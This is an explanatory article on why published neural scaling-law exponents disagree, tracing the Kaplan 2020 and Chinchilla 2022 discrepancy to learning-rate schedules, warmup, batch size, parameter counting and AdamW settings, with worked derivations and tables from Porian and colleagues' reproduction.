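# Why neural scaling-law fits disagree: learning-rate schedules, batch size and AdamW settings as hidden causes

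## What a scaling-law fit measures, and how a training setting can bias it

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's performance to its size, the amount of data it learns from, and the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers obtain one by training many small models, measuring their performance, and fitting a curve to the results. They then extend the curve to models they can't yet afford to train, or can afford to train only once. Developers of large language models use these curves mainly to decide, before an expensive training run begins, whether to use a fixed amount of computing power on a bigger model or a longer run.

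The two best-known scaling-law fits disagree about how to divide extra compute between model size and training data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 (0.88 before a correction for batch size), so most of any extra compute should go into a bigger model. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) put the power at about 0.50, which means that model and data should grow at the same rate. Their fit is known as Chinchilla, after the model they used to test it. Both groups trained many models, and both sets of results look like straight lines on the usual plots.

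### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

The curves predict the training loss. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The model's loss is the average over a large amount of text. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of Kaplan and colleagues would have a loss of about 10.8 nats, while good recent models have a loss near 2. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that as long as a model sees each text only once, its loss on the training text is a fair estimate of its loss on new text.

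Three quantities describe the scale of a run. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. D is the number of tokens it trains on. C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. A simple count connects them. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, hence 2 FLOPs. Working backwards from the error to the required change in each parameter costs about twice as much, hence 4 more. That gives

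C = 6ND.

By this rule, training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs. The rule omits some computation, mainly the comparison of each token with earlier ones in its context. Hoffmann and colleagues counted all the FLOPs for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The omitted part grows with context length, and *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 scaling-law papers, cautions that the rule may fail for contexts of 128,000 tokens or more. Authors also differ on which parameters to count in N, which makes a large difference for small models.

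### The loss surface and the best model size

Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss of a finished run with five constants:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, which no model can go below because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the added loss from having a finite model, because even a perfectly trained network of size N falls short of the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the added loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. The size exponent α and the data exponent β set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla itself, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94 nats, of which 0.08 comes from the size term and 0.16 from the data term.

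From this surface one can derive how the best model size grows. Hold C fixed. Then D = C/(6N), and the loss depends on N alone:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β.

A bigger N lowers the size term and raises the data term, since each added parameter uses up compute that could have gone to tokens. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel, that is, where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

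α·A·N^(−α−1) = β·B·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1).

Collecting the powers of N on one side gives

N^(α+β) = (αA/βB)·(C/6)^β,

and so the best size, written N*, is

N* = G·(C/6)^a, with a = β/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The power a is the allocation exponent. The best amount of data, D*, grows as C to the power α/(α+β). This power and a add up to one because N times D is proportional to C.

A large data exponent β favours a large model because the data term shrinks quickly as tokens are added. A modest increase in data is then enough, and the rest of the compute can go into parameters. When α and β are equal, a is exactly one half, whatever the other constants are. The published Chinchilla values give a = 0.28/0.62, or about 0.45. For a to reach 0.73, β would have to be 2.7 times α, and for a to reach 0.88, more than seven times.

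The same algebra gives the optimal number of tokens per parameter, D*/N* = C/(6N*²), which scales as C^(1−2a). This ratio stays the same at every scale only if a is one half, and the Chinchilla result is usually read as a constant ratio of about 20. If a is larger than one half, the ratio falls as compute grows.

On a plot of log N* against log C, the optimum is a straight line with slope a, which depends only on α and β. A and B appear only in G, which raises or lowers the whole line.

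### From training runs to an exponent

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent a from their runs in three ways, two of which later authors have used widely. In Approach 2, they chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, and trained models of different sizes at each, setting D so that every run at a given budget used the same amount of compute. For each budget, plotting loss against model size gives a U-shaped curve, called an IsoFLOP curve. Loss rises at the left end because the models are too small for the budget, and at the right end because they have had too little training. They fitted a parabola in log N to each curve, took its lowest point as N*, and fitted a straight line to log N* against log C. The slope of that line gave a = 0.49.

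Approach 3 fits all five constants of the loss surface to all the final losses at once, without using the valleys. A computer search adjusts the constants to bring the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses as close together as possible. The search uses a penalty called the Huber loss, which grows less steeply than squared error for large misses, so a few odd runs do not dominate the fit. Because the search can stop at a poor fit, Hoffmann and colleagues started it from 4,500 different points and kept the best result. With the fitted constants, the formula a = β/(α+β) gave 0.46.

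Li and colleagues separate fits that look only for the best ratio of model size to data from fits that predict the loss itself. Approach 2 is the first kind. It finds the model size with the lowest loss at each compute budget, but does not predict how the loss will fall at larger scale. Approach 3 also predicts the loss, but it has five constants, and changes in some can partly offset changes in others. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) say in *Ambiguous Fits* that Approach 3 is still the standard method, and show that constants that fit the same runs almost equally well can lead to very different forecasts. They divide the process of producing a scaling law into four stages: designing the recipe for the models, training them, evaluating them, and fitting the curve. The losses used in either approach therefore depend on the first three stages.

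### The settings behind each run

The loss L(N,D) depends on the training configuration as well as on model size N and the number of training tokens D. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) explain in a footnote to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that L(N,D) would ideally be the loss of the best possible model of size N, trained in the best possible way on D tokens. In practice, researchers choose a single configuration for each pair of values. If their choice is nearly ideal at one scale and poor at another, the fit will attribute the resulting difference in loss to N and D.

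The learning rate is the most important of these choices. Each training step uses a batch of text to calculate the direction in which every parameter should move to reduce the loss (the gradient), and the learning rate sets how far the parameters move. A rate that is too small slows training, and one that is too large typically makes the loss diverge. The rate also follows a schedule during a run, and most schedules begin with a warmup, in which the rate rises from near zero to its peak, usually linearly. After experiments on several kinds of network, Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, concluded that by far the main benefit of warmup is that it lets the network tolerate a higher peak. With the peak held fixed, a longer warmup brought only marginal gains. *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training* (2024) notes that the learning rate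 only scales the size of each update, so warmup must work by making the early updates smaller.

Warmup length matters for a scaling fit because warmup tokens use as much compute as any others, but the model's weights change less on each one. A warmup of one billion tokens takes up half of a two-billion-token run but only 0.5% of a 200-billion-token run, so giving every model the same warmup affects short runs more than long ones.

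After the peak, cosine decay lowers the learning rate along half a cosine wave, typically to a tenth of the peak. The curve spans the whole run, so researchers have to fix the length of training in advance. Halfway through, the learning rate is still about 55% of the peak, and the model's loss is higher than it would have been if the run had been planned to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues found that performance was clearly worse when the cosine was more than 25% longer than the run. A cooldown schedule doesn't require a length fixed in advance, because it holds the rate constant after warmup and lowers it only in a short final phase. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports that, for a model of 210 million parameters, a cooldown over the last fifth of training matched a well-tuned cosine almost exactly. Since a cooldown can start from any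 saved state, one long run can supply finished models for many different training lengths.

The number of training tokens, D, equals the batch size (the number of tokens in one step) times the number of steps. Kaplan and colleagues used 524,288 tokens per step for most of their runs. At that batch size, a run of 100 million tokens has only about 190 steps. Smaller batches allow more steps for the same D, but each gradient is noisier. Larger batches reduce the number of steps needed, but beyond the critical batch size that number no longer falls in proportion, and the extra compute helps little.

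The last setting belongs to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Most of the models in this literature use Adam, introduced by Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, or its variant AdamW. For every parameter Adam keeps two running averages, one of recent gradients g and one of their squares:

m ← β1·m + (1−β1)·g

v ← β2·v + (1−β2)·g².

Adam moves each parameter by the learning rate times m/√v, after correcting both averages for starting at zero. Dividing by √v makes the step size nearly independent of the gradient's size, and a parameter whose gradient often changes sign moves less. AdamW differs in how it applies weight decay, a steady pull of the parameters towards zero. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) removed weight decay from the gradient and applied it separately, which made the best amount of decay less dependent on the learning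 rate.

The constants β1 and β2 determine how far back the averages reach. An average with constant β2 covers roughly the last 1/(1−β2) steps, so 0.999 means about a thousand steps and 0.95 about twenty. Kingma and Ba recommended 0.9 for β1 and 0.999 for β2, but practice has since shifted toward a lower β2. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) lists 0.999 for Google's BERT, an early language model, and 0.95 for GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3. Twenty steps cover much less text when the batch is small, and Porian and colleagues found 0.95 a poor choice for small batches.

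Scaling laws and optimizers share some symbols. The data exponent β is estimated by fitting a curve to the results of finished runs, while AdamW β2 is a setting that an engineer chooses before training. The two are unrelated, as are the size exponent α and the learning rate that Kingma and Ba also call α. Writing "AdamW β2" in full is clumsy but avoids confusing it with the data exponent.

Developers now fit scaling laws for training settings too. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on a recent language model, trained models of about 5 and 10 billion parameters on 100 to 600 billion tokens, varied the learning rate and batch size for each pair of N and D, and fitted the best values as functions of scale. The results depended strongly on the text used to measure the loss and on the form of the fitted equation. For batches of 33 million tokens, the fit gives a learning rate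 of 5.1 × 10^-4, while another developer's published formula gives roughly 3.2 × 10^-4 after an approximate adjustment for its different schedule. The models differ, so the two values need not agree, but even a well-tuned setting is an extrapolated estimate that can be right at one end of a range of scales and wrong at the other.

### Slope and intercept

Suppose that a study's estimate of the best model size is off by some factor k, which may depend on compute. The study then plots k·N* where it should plot N*. In logarithms, since N* is proportional to C^a,

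log(k·N*) = log k + a·log C + constant.

If k is the same at every budget, it shifts every point vertically by log k and doesn't change the slope. If k changes with C, the points at one end of the line move further than those at the other, which changes the slope. In the simplest case, k is a power of compute, C^δ, and the study reports an exponent of a + δ instead of a.

If the true exponent is 0.50 and the largest compute budget is 10,000 times the smallest, the true N* grows 100-fold over that range. If a training setting makes the measured N* a quarter of its true value at the smallest budget, and the error shrinks steadily to zero at the largest, the measured N* grows 400-fold. Over four powers of ten in compute, this adds log10(4)/4, or about 0.15, to the slope, so the fitted exponent is about 0.65.

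An error that fades steadily in this way leaves the points on a perfectly straight line, so the plot would not reveal it. The usual error bars would not reveal it either, because they come from refitting random subsets of the runs, and every subset carries the same bias. Even an error confined to one budget can cause most of the bias. With five evenly spaced budgets and only the estimate at the smallest one four times too low, an ordinary least-squares line has a slope of 0.62. The same error at the middle budget would not change the slope. A wide range of compute gives some protection. A fourfold error that fades steadily adds 0.30 to the slope when the budgets span two powers of ten, but only 0.075 when they span eight.

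The tilt becomes a serious problem when the line is extrapolated. In the example, the line is correct at the largest measured budget, but at a budget 10,000 times larger it gives a model four times too large, even though all the measured errors were underestimates. A constant error does not grow with extrapolation, but it still matters. If N* is four times too low at every scale, the tokens per parameter come out sixteen times too high, at 320 instead of 20.

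Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated both cases in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, using artificial data with known exponents and no noise. When they placed the runs off-centre by the same factor at every budget, Approach 2 recovered the exponent exactly and got only the intercept wrong. When the offset grew with compute, the exponent was wrong too. These errors arose in the fitting, whereas a training setting changes the losses before they are fitted, but the effect on the fitted line is the same.

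A training setting shifts N* when it raises the loss more on one side of the IsoFLOP curve's minimum than on the other. Adding the same amount to every run's loss raises the curve without moving the minimum. Because compute is fixed along the curve, larger models train on fewer tokens. Anything that penalises short runs, such as an overlong warmup or a batch so large that few steps remain, therefore raises the right-hand side of the curve and moves the apparent optimum towards smaller models. At large budgets, all the runs near the optimum are long, so the penalty fades. N* is therefore underestimated mainly at small budgets, which makes the fitted exponent too high, as in the worked example.

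Even a small penalty can move the lowest point of a valley, because the valleys are shallow. On the published Chinchilla surface, at a budget of 10^19 FLOPs, the best model has about 230 million parameters and a loss near 2.99 nats. A model half that size, trained on twice as many tokens, has a loss only about 0.03 nats, or one percent, higher. A setting that adds about 0.06 nats each time the number of tokens halves would therefore be enough to halve the model size at the lowest point. The valleys on this surface also become about four times flatter as compute grows 10,000-fold, so a penalty has to shrink faster than the valleys flatten for its effect on N* to die away.

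A choice of this kind is a hidden confounder because it affects the loss by an amount that changes with scale, and the fitted formula has no term for it. Readers often cannot check for one. Of the 51 papers Li and colleagues surveyed, 11 did not describe the training procedure, and 15 did not give the method for counting parameters or compute.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue on theoretical grounds that slopes should hardly differ between models. They hold that α and β are both close to one third in all current language models, for reasons that do not depend on the details of data or architecture. Then a is one half, and real differences between models show up only in the coefficients, and so in the intercept. If they are right, a measured exponent of 0.73 must come from how someone ran the experiment or counted its quantities, or from models too small to follow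 the large-scale pattern. Their evidence is suggestive, but their main fits impose the value of one third and leave out runs with too little training. They say that fits with free exponents also work well.

Under their theory, a setting could even change the slope, because the loss depends on the learning rate summed over all steps and only indirectly on tokens. Suppose a developer increases the batch size as D^0.4 and raises the learning rate as the square root of the batch size. The summed learning rate then grows only as D^0.8, so the apparent data exponent drops from 0.33 to 0.27 and the exponent a from 0.50 to 0.44, with no change in the model or the text. Liu and Gore expect careful tuning to keep this effect small.

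A difference of 0.1 or 0.2 in an exponent has a large effect when compute grows by orders of magnitude. The table shows what the disputed values imply for a 1,000-fold increase in compute, starting from a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Allocation exponent a | Growth in model size | Growth in training data | Tokens per parameter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32-fold | 32-fold | 20 |
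| 0.73 | 155-fold | 6.5-fold | 0.8 |
| 0.88 | 437-fold | 2.3-fold | 0.1 |

If training compute grows 1,000-fold from a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, an exponent of 0.50 leads to 32 billion parameters and about 630 billion tokens, while an exponent of 0.88 leads to 437 billion parameters and 46 billion tokens.

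## Kaplan 2020 and Chinchilla 2022: two fits that disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They used WebText2, which contains about 23 billion tokens from 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

Nearly every run followed the same recipe. Each step used 2^19 tokens, split into 512 sequences of 1,024. The learning rate rose linearly for 3,000 steps (1.6 billion tokens) and then followed a cosine down to zero at step 250,000. By then a model would have processed 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the text. Mainly the peak learning rate changed with model size, following a rule of thumb that gave about 0.0023 for a thousand parameters and 0.00035 for a billion.

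The recipe suited their first question, how low the loss gets at each model size once further training barely helps. They found a clean power law in which doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%.

Kaplan and colleagues also counted parameters in an unusual way. They left out of N both the transformer's embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary, and its output layer, which turns the final vector into a score for every token. They also left the output layer's arithmetic out of C. They did this because models with different numbers of layers fell on different curves when embeddings were included, while all but the most extreme shapes fell on a single curve when embeddings were excluded.

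Kaplan et al. leave the embedding matrix out of their parameter count, N, which is about 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width (the length of each token's vector). A model with 48 layers of width 1,600 has 1.47 billion parameters by this count and another 80 million in its embedding matrix, so the omission hardly matters. It matters much more for a model with a single layer of width 8, which has 768 parameters by this count and 402,000 in its embedding matrix.

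To find the best model size for a given amount of compute, they reused the loss curves of these long runs. For each value of C, they looked up the loss of every model at the step where it had used that much compute, and picked the model with the lowest loss. Porian and colleagues give the resulting line as

N* = 1.6 × 10^9 · (C / 8.64 × 10^19)^0.88.

The constant 8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs is one petaflop-day, or 10^15 operations a second for a day. With that much compute, the best model has 1.6 billion parameters and, since C = 6ND, has trained on 9 billion tokens. The reading therefore comes from a point 7% of the way through the planned run.

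### From 0.88 to 0.73

Kaplan and colleagues realised that their fixed batch size had distorted this line, and corrected for it by calculation. They used a rule from earlier work on large-batch training. To reach a given loss with batch size B, a model needs

steps = S_min · (1 + B_crit/B)

tokens = D_min · (1 + B/B_crit).

S_min is the smallest number of steps that can reach that loss, however large the batch, and D_min is the smallest number of tokens, however small the batch. A run at the critical batch size, B_crit, needs 2 × S_min steps and 2 × D_min tokens.

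The critical batch size, B_crit, grows during training. At first, almost any sample of text moves the parameters in much the same direction, so a small batch is enough. Later the directions vary more, so averaging over more samples helps. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of two sizes at many batch sizes and found that B_crit depends on the loss, not on model size. Their fit was B_crit = 2 × 10^8 / L^4.8 tokens, so B_crit doubles each time the loss falls by 13%. The table applies this fit to their batch of 524,288 tokens.

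| Loss (nats) | Critical batch size (tokens) | Compute used, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39,000 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 94,000 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 272,000 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1,070,000 | 1.5 |

By this estimate, a small run that stopped at a loss of 6 wasted 93% of its compute, while a larger run that reached a loss of 3 wasted a third. The correction divides each run's compute by the factor in the last column to get C_min, the compute the run would have needed with a very small batch.

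The factor depends on the loss alone. Whichever model reaches a loss of 4 with the least compute before the correction therefore also does so after it, and only the compute plotted against that model changes. Between a loss of 5 and a loss of 3, the published fits imply that compute grows about 7,800-fold at the fixed batch size and the best model about 2,700-fold, which is a slope of 0.88. Dividing the compute by 6.6 at one end and by 1.5 at the other stretches the 7,800-fold to about 34,000-fold. The model sizes stay where they were, so the slope drops to about 0.75. From all their adjusted results, Kaplan and colleagues obtained

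N* = 1.3 × 10^9 · (C_min / 8.64 × 10^19)^0.73.

Under this law, with ten times as much compute, the optimal model is 5.4 times as large and trains on 1.9 times as many tokens. Almost all the extra tokens go into larger batches, because the number of steps grows only as C_min^0.03. The compute-optimal run stops at a loss about 10% above what the same model would eventually reach. Kaplan et al. concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

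The correction removed one large hidden confounder. However, it involved no new training runs and relied on the fitted formula for B_crit, which its authors did not trust far outside the losses they had measured. They had not trained at the critical batch size itself, because it depends on the loss a run is meant to reach, which made it "a moving target". The correction left the warmup, the cosine schedule and the parameter counting unchanged.

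### Three estimates near one half

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many in the earlier study had fewer than 100 million. They included the embedding matrix and the output layer when counting both parameters and compute. They gave each run its own cosine schedule, which lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak by the end of that run.

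Besides the parabolas of Approach 2 and the loss surface of Approach 3, the Chinchilla paper used a method close to the one behind the 0.88. Approach 1 trained each of a fixed set of model sizes four times, with cosine schedules whose lengths spanned a factor of 16. At each of 1,500 compute levels, it selected the run with the lowest loss at that point, finished or not, and fitted a line to the sizes of the selected models. Because each size had runs of several lengths, a short run that had completed its cosine could be selected over a long run still in progress. Every selected point lay in the last 15% of its run.

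| Method | Allocation exponent a | 10th to 90th percentile | Tokens for a trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach 1 | 0.50 | 0.488–0.502 | 21 trillion |
| Approach 2 | 0.49 | 0.462–0.534 | 27 trillion |
| Approach 3 | 0.46 | 0.454–0.455 | 94 trillion |

The ranges come from refitting random samples of 80% of the data. The small differences between the three exponents matter when extrapolating. For a trillion-parameter model, Approach 3 gives over four times as many tokens as Approach 1. Approach 3's range is also suspiciously narrow and does not overlap with the other two. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) lists a later refit of the same data, intended to correct errors in the original fitting, that gives an exponent of 0.51.

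The choice of training text made little difference. Approach 2 gave 0.50 on C4, a public collection of web pages, and 0.53 on code from GitHub.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that the line was slightly curved. Separate fits to the small, middle and large budgets had different slopes, and the best model size grew more slowly at high compute. They left the curvature out of their predictions, but warned that even their law might overestimate the best size for very large budgets. Their exponent of 0.50 is therefore an average over the range they measured.

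### Extending both laws to Chinchilla's budget

At a moderate budget of about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs, the adjusted Kaplan law and Approach 1 both give a model of one billion parameters. This assumes that C_min is half the compute, as it is for a run at the critical batch size. Above that budget, their predictions diverge because their slopes differ.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two predictions at 10^21 FLOPs, where the adjusted Kaplan law gave 4.68 billion parameters and Approach 1 gave 2.86 billion. They trained one model close to each size, with the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss. Because these settings matched, the result is strong evidence that the Kaplan prediction was too large at that budget. However, a single comparison at one budget provides little evidence about the slope.

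Chinchilla's budget was almost 600 times larger, at 5.88 × 10^23 FLOPs or about 6,800 petaflop-days. The raw Kaplan law then gives

1.6 × 10^9 · 6,800^0.88 ≈ 3.8 trillion parameters,

and the adjusted law gives

1.3 × 10^9 · 6,800^0.73 ≈ 0.8 trillion.

The second figure treats the whole budget as C_min. Counting only half of the budget, as in the test at 10^21 FLOPs, lowers the figure to about 0.5 trillion parameters, still seven times the size of Chinchilla.

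The table compares each choice with Gopher, the 280-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained before Chinchilla with about the same compute. The last column is calculated from the loss surface with its published constants.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss from the Chinchilla surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.94 |
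| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 1.99 |
| Adjusted Kaplan law | 0.8 trillion | 120 billion | 0.15 | 2.05 |
| Raw Kaplan law | 3.8 trillion | 26 billion | 0.007 | 2.21 |

The losses in the last two rows are rough because the formula was fitted to models of at most 16 billion parameters. Using the formula also assumes that Hoffmann and colleagues were right, so the comparison reflects their side of the dispute. Going from the raw law to Chinchilla shrinks the model more than 50-fold and lowers the predicted loss by about a quarter of a nat.

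It would be unfair to hold Kaplan and colleagues to these figures, because they extrapolate far beyond the data. Chinchilla's compute budget is about 500 times the 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPs that a complete run of their largest model would have used. They also knew that their laws could not hold forever. Their compute law predicts that loss falls steadily while the amount of data grows slowly, so the predicted loss eventually drops below what their separate data law allows. They estimated that this contradiction would arise at around 10,000 petaflop-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. Chinchilla's budget is slightly below that compute estimate.

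### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction by comparing Chinchilla with Gopher. Their three approaches put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and they chose the upper end for Chinchilla. If the adjusted Kaplan law had been right, Gopher should have performed better, because it was much closer to the size that law recommended.

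Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% of questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and did worse in only four subjects. On 62 varied tasks from a collection called BIG-bench, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%, with Chinchilla doing worse on four tasks. It also predicted text better on every part of the Pile, a standard collection of test documents. Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on the Pile result because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages.

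The comparison was less controlled than the one at 10^21 FLOPs. Chinchilla's training run used AdamW instead of Adam and kept a more precise copy of the weights. Its batches were half the size of Gopher's, and its peak learning rate was 2.5 times as high. The tokeniser and the mix of text also differed slightly. In a separate trial on a 680-million-parameter model, AdamW and the more precise weights together clearly beat Gopher's set-up, so some of Chinchilla's lead must come from better training rather than its size.

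It is hard to tell how much of Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher came from the new settings, since DeepMind trained no 280-billion-parameter model with them. The gap is large, and the cleaner test at smaller scale agrees, so the conclusion that Gopher was too big for its compute budget looks safe. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate scale. Two models at one budget cannot determine the exponent, so the evidence for 0.50 still comes from the 400 smaller runs.

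### The learning-rate explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues pointed to two differences that might explain the disagreement. The first was model size, because if the line is curved, a fit to very small models will have a different slope from a fit to larger ones. The second, which later writers took up, was the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every model, set to last about 130 billion tokens, and had used losses measured long before it ended.

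Such a reading is too high because each gradient is computed from a small batch of text and is therefore partly random. While the learning rate is high, this randomness keeps pushing the parameters away from the best nearby values, which keeps the loss higher. As the rate falls, the pushes get smaller and the loss drops. In a run planned for 9 billion tokens, this drop happens before the run ends. In a run planned for 131 billion tokens, the learning rate after 9 billion is still 99% of its peak and the drop is still far off, so the loss at that point is higher than a finished 9-billion-token run would reach.

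Both papers contain evidence of this. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that decaying the learning rate to zero tended to bring a fixed improvement near the end of training. In the Chinchilla paper, models trained with AdamW did not overtake those trained with Adam until about 80% of the way through the cosine schedule, but finished clearly ahead, so a comparison at the halfway point would have wrongly favoured Adam.

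Hoffmann and colleagues measured how much a schedule that is too long hurts performance. They fixed the number of training steps and varied the cosine length from 1 to 5 times that number, then repeated the experiment with a different number of steps. The table lists the six lengths they tried and the learning rate each would give at the end of the run, for a cosine that eventually falls to a tenth of the peak rate.

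| Cosine length, relative to the run | Learning rate at the end of the run, relative to the peak |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 1.1 | 12% |
| 1.25 | 19% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 5 | 91% |

Making the cosine schedule more than 25% longer than the training run clearly worsened the final loss. The mismatch in the earlier study was far greater. At one petaflop-day, the schedule was about 15 times longer than the part of the run that produced the loss reading. The losses behind the 0.88 figure were therefore very likely too high.

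Hoffmann and colleagues argued that the fixed schedule makes training on fewer than 130 billion tokens look less effective than it is, which "eventually contributes" to the conclusion that models should grow faster than data. This would be another penalty on short runs that shrinks as budgets grow, making the fitted line too steep and its exponent too high.

The loss penalty from the missing decay may not have faded at all over this range. Under the raw Kaplan law, the best run uses 3 billion tokens at 0.0001 petaflop-days and 9 billion at 1 petaflop-day. Both fall at the very start of the cosine schedule, where the learning rate is still above 98% of its peak. If the missing decay raised every run's loss by about the same amount, as the "fixed improvement" suggests it might, the minimum of each IsoFLOP curve would stay at the same place.

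The learning-rate schedule could explain the disagreement by itself only if its effect on loss varied greatly across runs. With the published size exponent of 0.34, the unfinished runs would need an apparent data exponent of about 0.92, compared with 0.28 in the finished ones, for optimal model size to grow with compute at an exponent of 0.73.

The cosine-length experiment shows that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, and roughly when the increase becomes visible, but not whether the mismatch changes the allocation exponent. Testing that requires training models of many sizes at several budgets, with and without matched schedules, and comparing the resulting exponents. Porian and colleagues point out that Hoffmann and colleagues did not do this. When Porian and colleagues ran such a comparison, the exponent hardly changed.

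Porian and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis, as originally worded, could refer to both the warmup and the decay in a learning-rate schedule. They take it to mean decay, because the experiment on cosine length kept the warmup fixed and later papers read the claim that way.

Kaplan and colleagues had also considered the schedule and called the choice "mostly irrelevant". They tried many decay shapes on a model of 3 million parameters and found no differences distinguishable from chance. But they compared only final losses, so the experiment could not reveal a problem with losses measured partway through a run. The test was also coarse, because repeated runs differed by about 0.05 nats, and at small budgets using a model half the best size can raise the loss by less than that. They came closer to the problem in their caveats, where they wrote that short runs might tolerate a higher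 learning rate than long ones and that they had not tried this.

The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* offers a related explanation, attributing the Kaplan result to extrapolation from the early part of training, before the models had converged. Stopping before convergence cannot in itself be the mistake, because both studies found that stopping early makes the best use of a fixed compute budget. Chinchilla's own training also stopped before convergence, since according to the fitted loss surface, unlimited further data would have lowered its loss by another 0.16 nats.

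## Porian et al. 2024: removing the causes of the Kaplan exponent one by one

To test the learning-rate explanation, Porian and colleagues first trained models with a recipe close to Kaplan's from 2020 and got nearly the same exponent. They then corrected one choice at a time, refitting the line after each correction, until the exponent reached one half. The two original studies differed in too many ways to tell how much each difference mattered, but correcting the choices separately gives an estimate for each.

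### Sixteen models and twelve budgets

The experiments consist of over 900 training runs. The models use a modern transformer design derived from Meta's Llama models and come in 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, each roughly 1.4 times the one before. The compute budgets start at 1.25 × 10^16 FLOPs and double eleven times, to 2.56 × 10^19. The whole project used 3.03 × 10^21 FLOPs, about as much as one run at Chinchilla's largest IsoFLOP budget.

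Porian and colleagues ran each experiment on two datasets. RefinedWeb holds about 600 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and resembles the web text that made up roughly half of Chinchilla's training data. OpenWebText2 holds about 30 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, like the text Kaplan and colleagues used. If the choice of text had caused the disagreement, the same recipe would have given clearly different exponents on the two datasets.

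Porian and colleagues followed Approach 2 but used a smooth interpolated curve instead of a parabola. They repeated the fit for each compute budget many times, adding random noise to the losses based on how much repeated runs differed. They took the median model size at the curves' lowest points as N* and used the spread to weight that budget in the straight-line fit. The 95% intervals in the table come from the same procedure, so they cover only measurement noise.

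| Experiment | a on RefinedWeb | a on OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter (RefinedWeb) | Predicted best size at Chinchilla's compute (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan recipe and counting | 0.835 (0.82–0.85) | 0.864 (0.82–0.90) | 8 to 1,536 | 3 trillion |
| Output layer counted | 0.706 (0.69–0.72) | 0.699 (0.66–0.72) | 9 to 232 | 787 billion |
| Warmup also scaled to model size | 0.602 (0.59–0.62) | 0.603 (0.57–0.63) | 7 to 50 | 292 billion |
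| As the row above, plus matched cosine decay | 0.571 (0.56–0.59) | 0.574 (0.54–0.61) | 10 to 39 | 183 billion |
| Scaled warmup, tuned optimiser, no decay | 0.497 (0.49–0.50) | 0.518 (0.49–0.54) | 14 to 16 | 77 billion |

The reproduction in the top row copies the Kaplan batch size, warmup, cosine schedule and parameter count. It differs from the 2020 study in using a context of 2,048 tokens instead of 1,024, a newer architecture, and the same peak learning rate of 0.003 for every model. The interval for the exponent includes the original 0.88 on OpenWebText2, but its upper end is only 0.85 on RefinedWeb.

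*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents and reports that the corrections moved a from about 0.88 to about 0.50. This slightly overstates their effect, because the experiment began at 0.835 on RefinedWeb and 0.864 on OpenWebText2. The gap of 0.02 to 0.05 between those values and 0.88 must come from something Porian and colleagues did not reproduce, or from chance.

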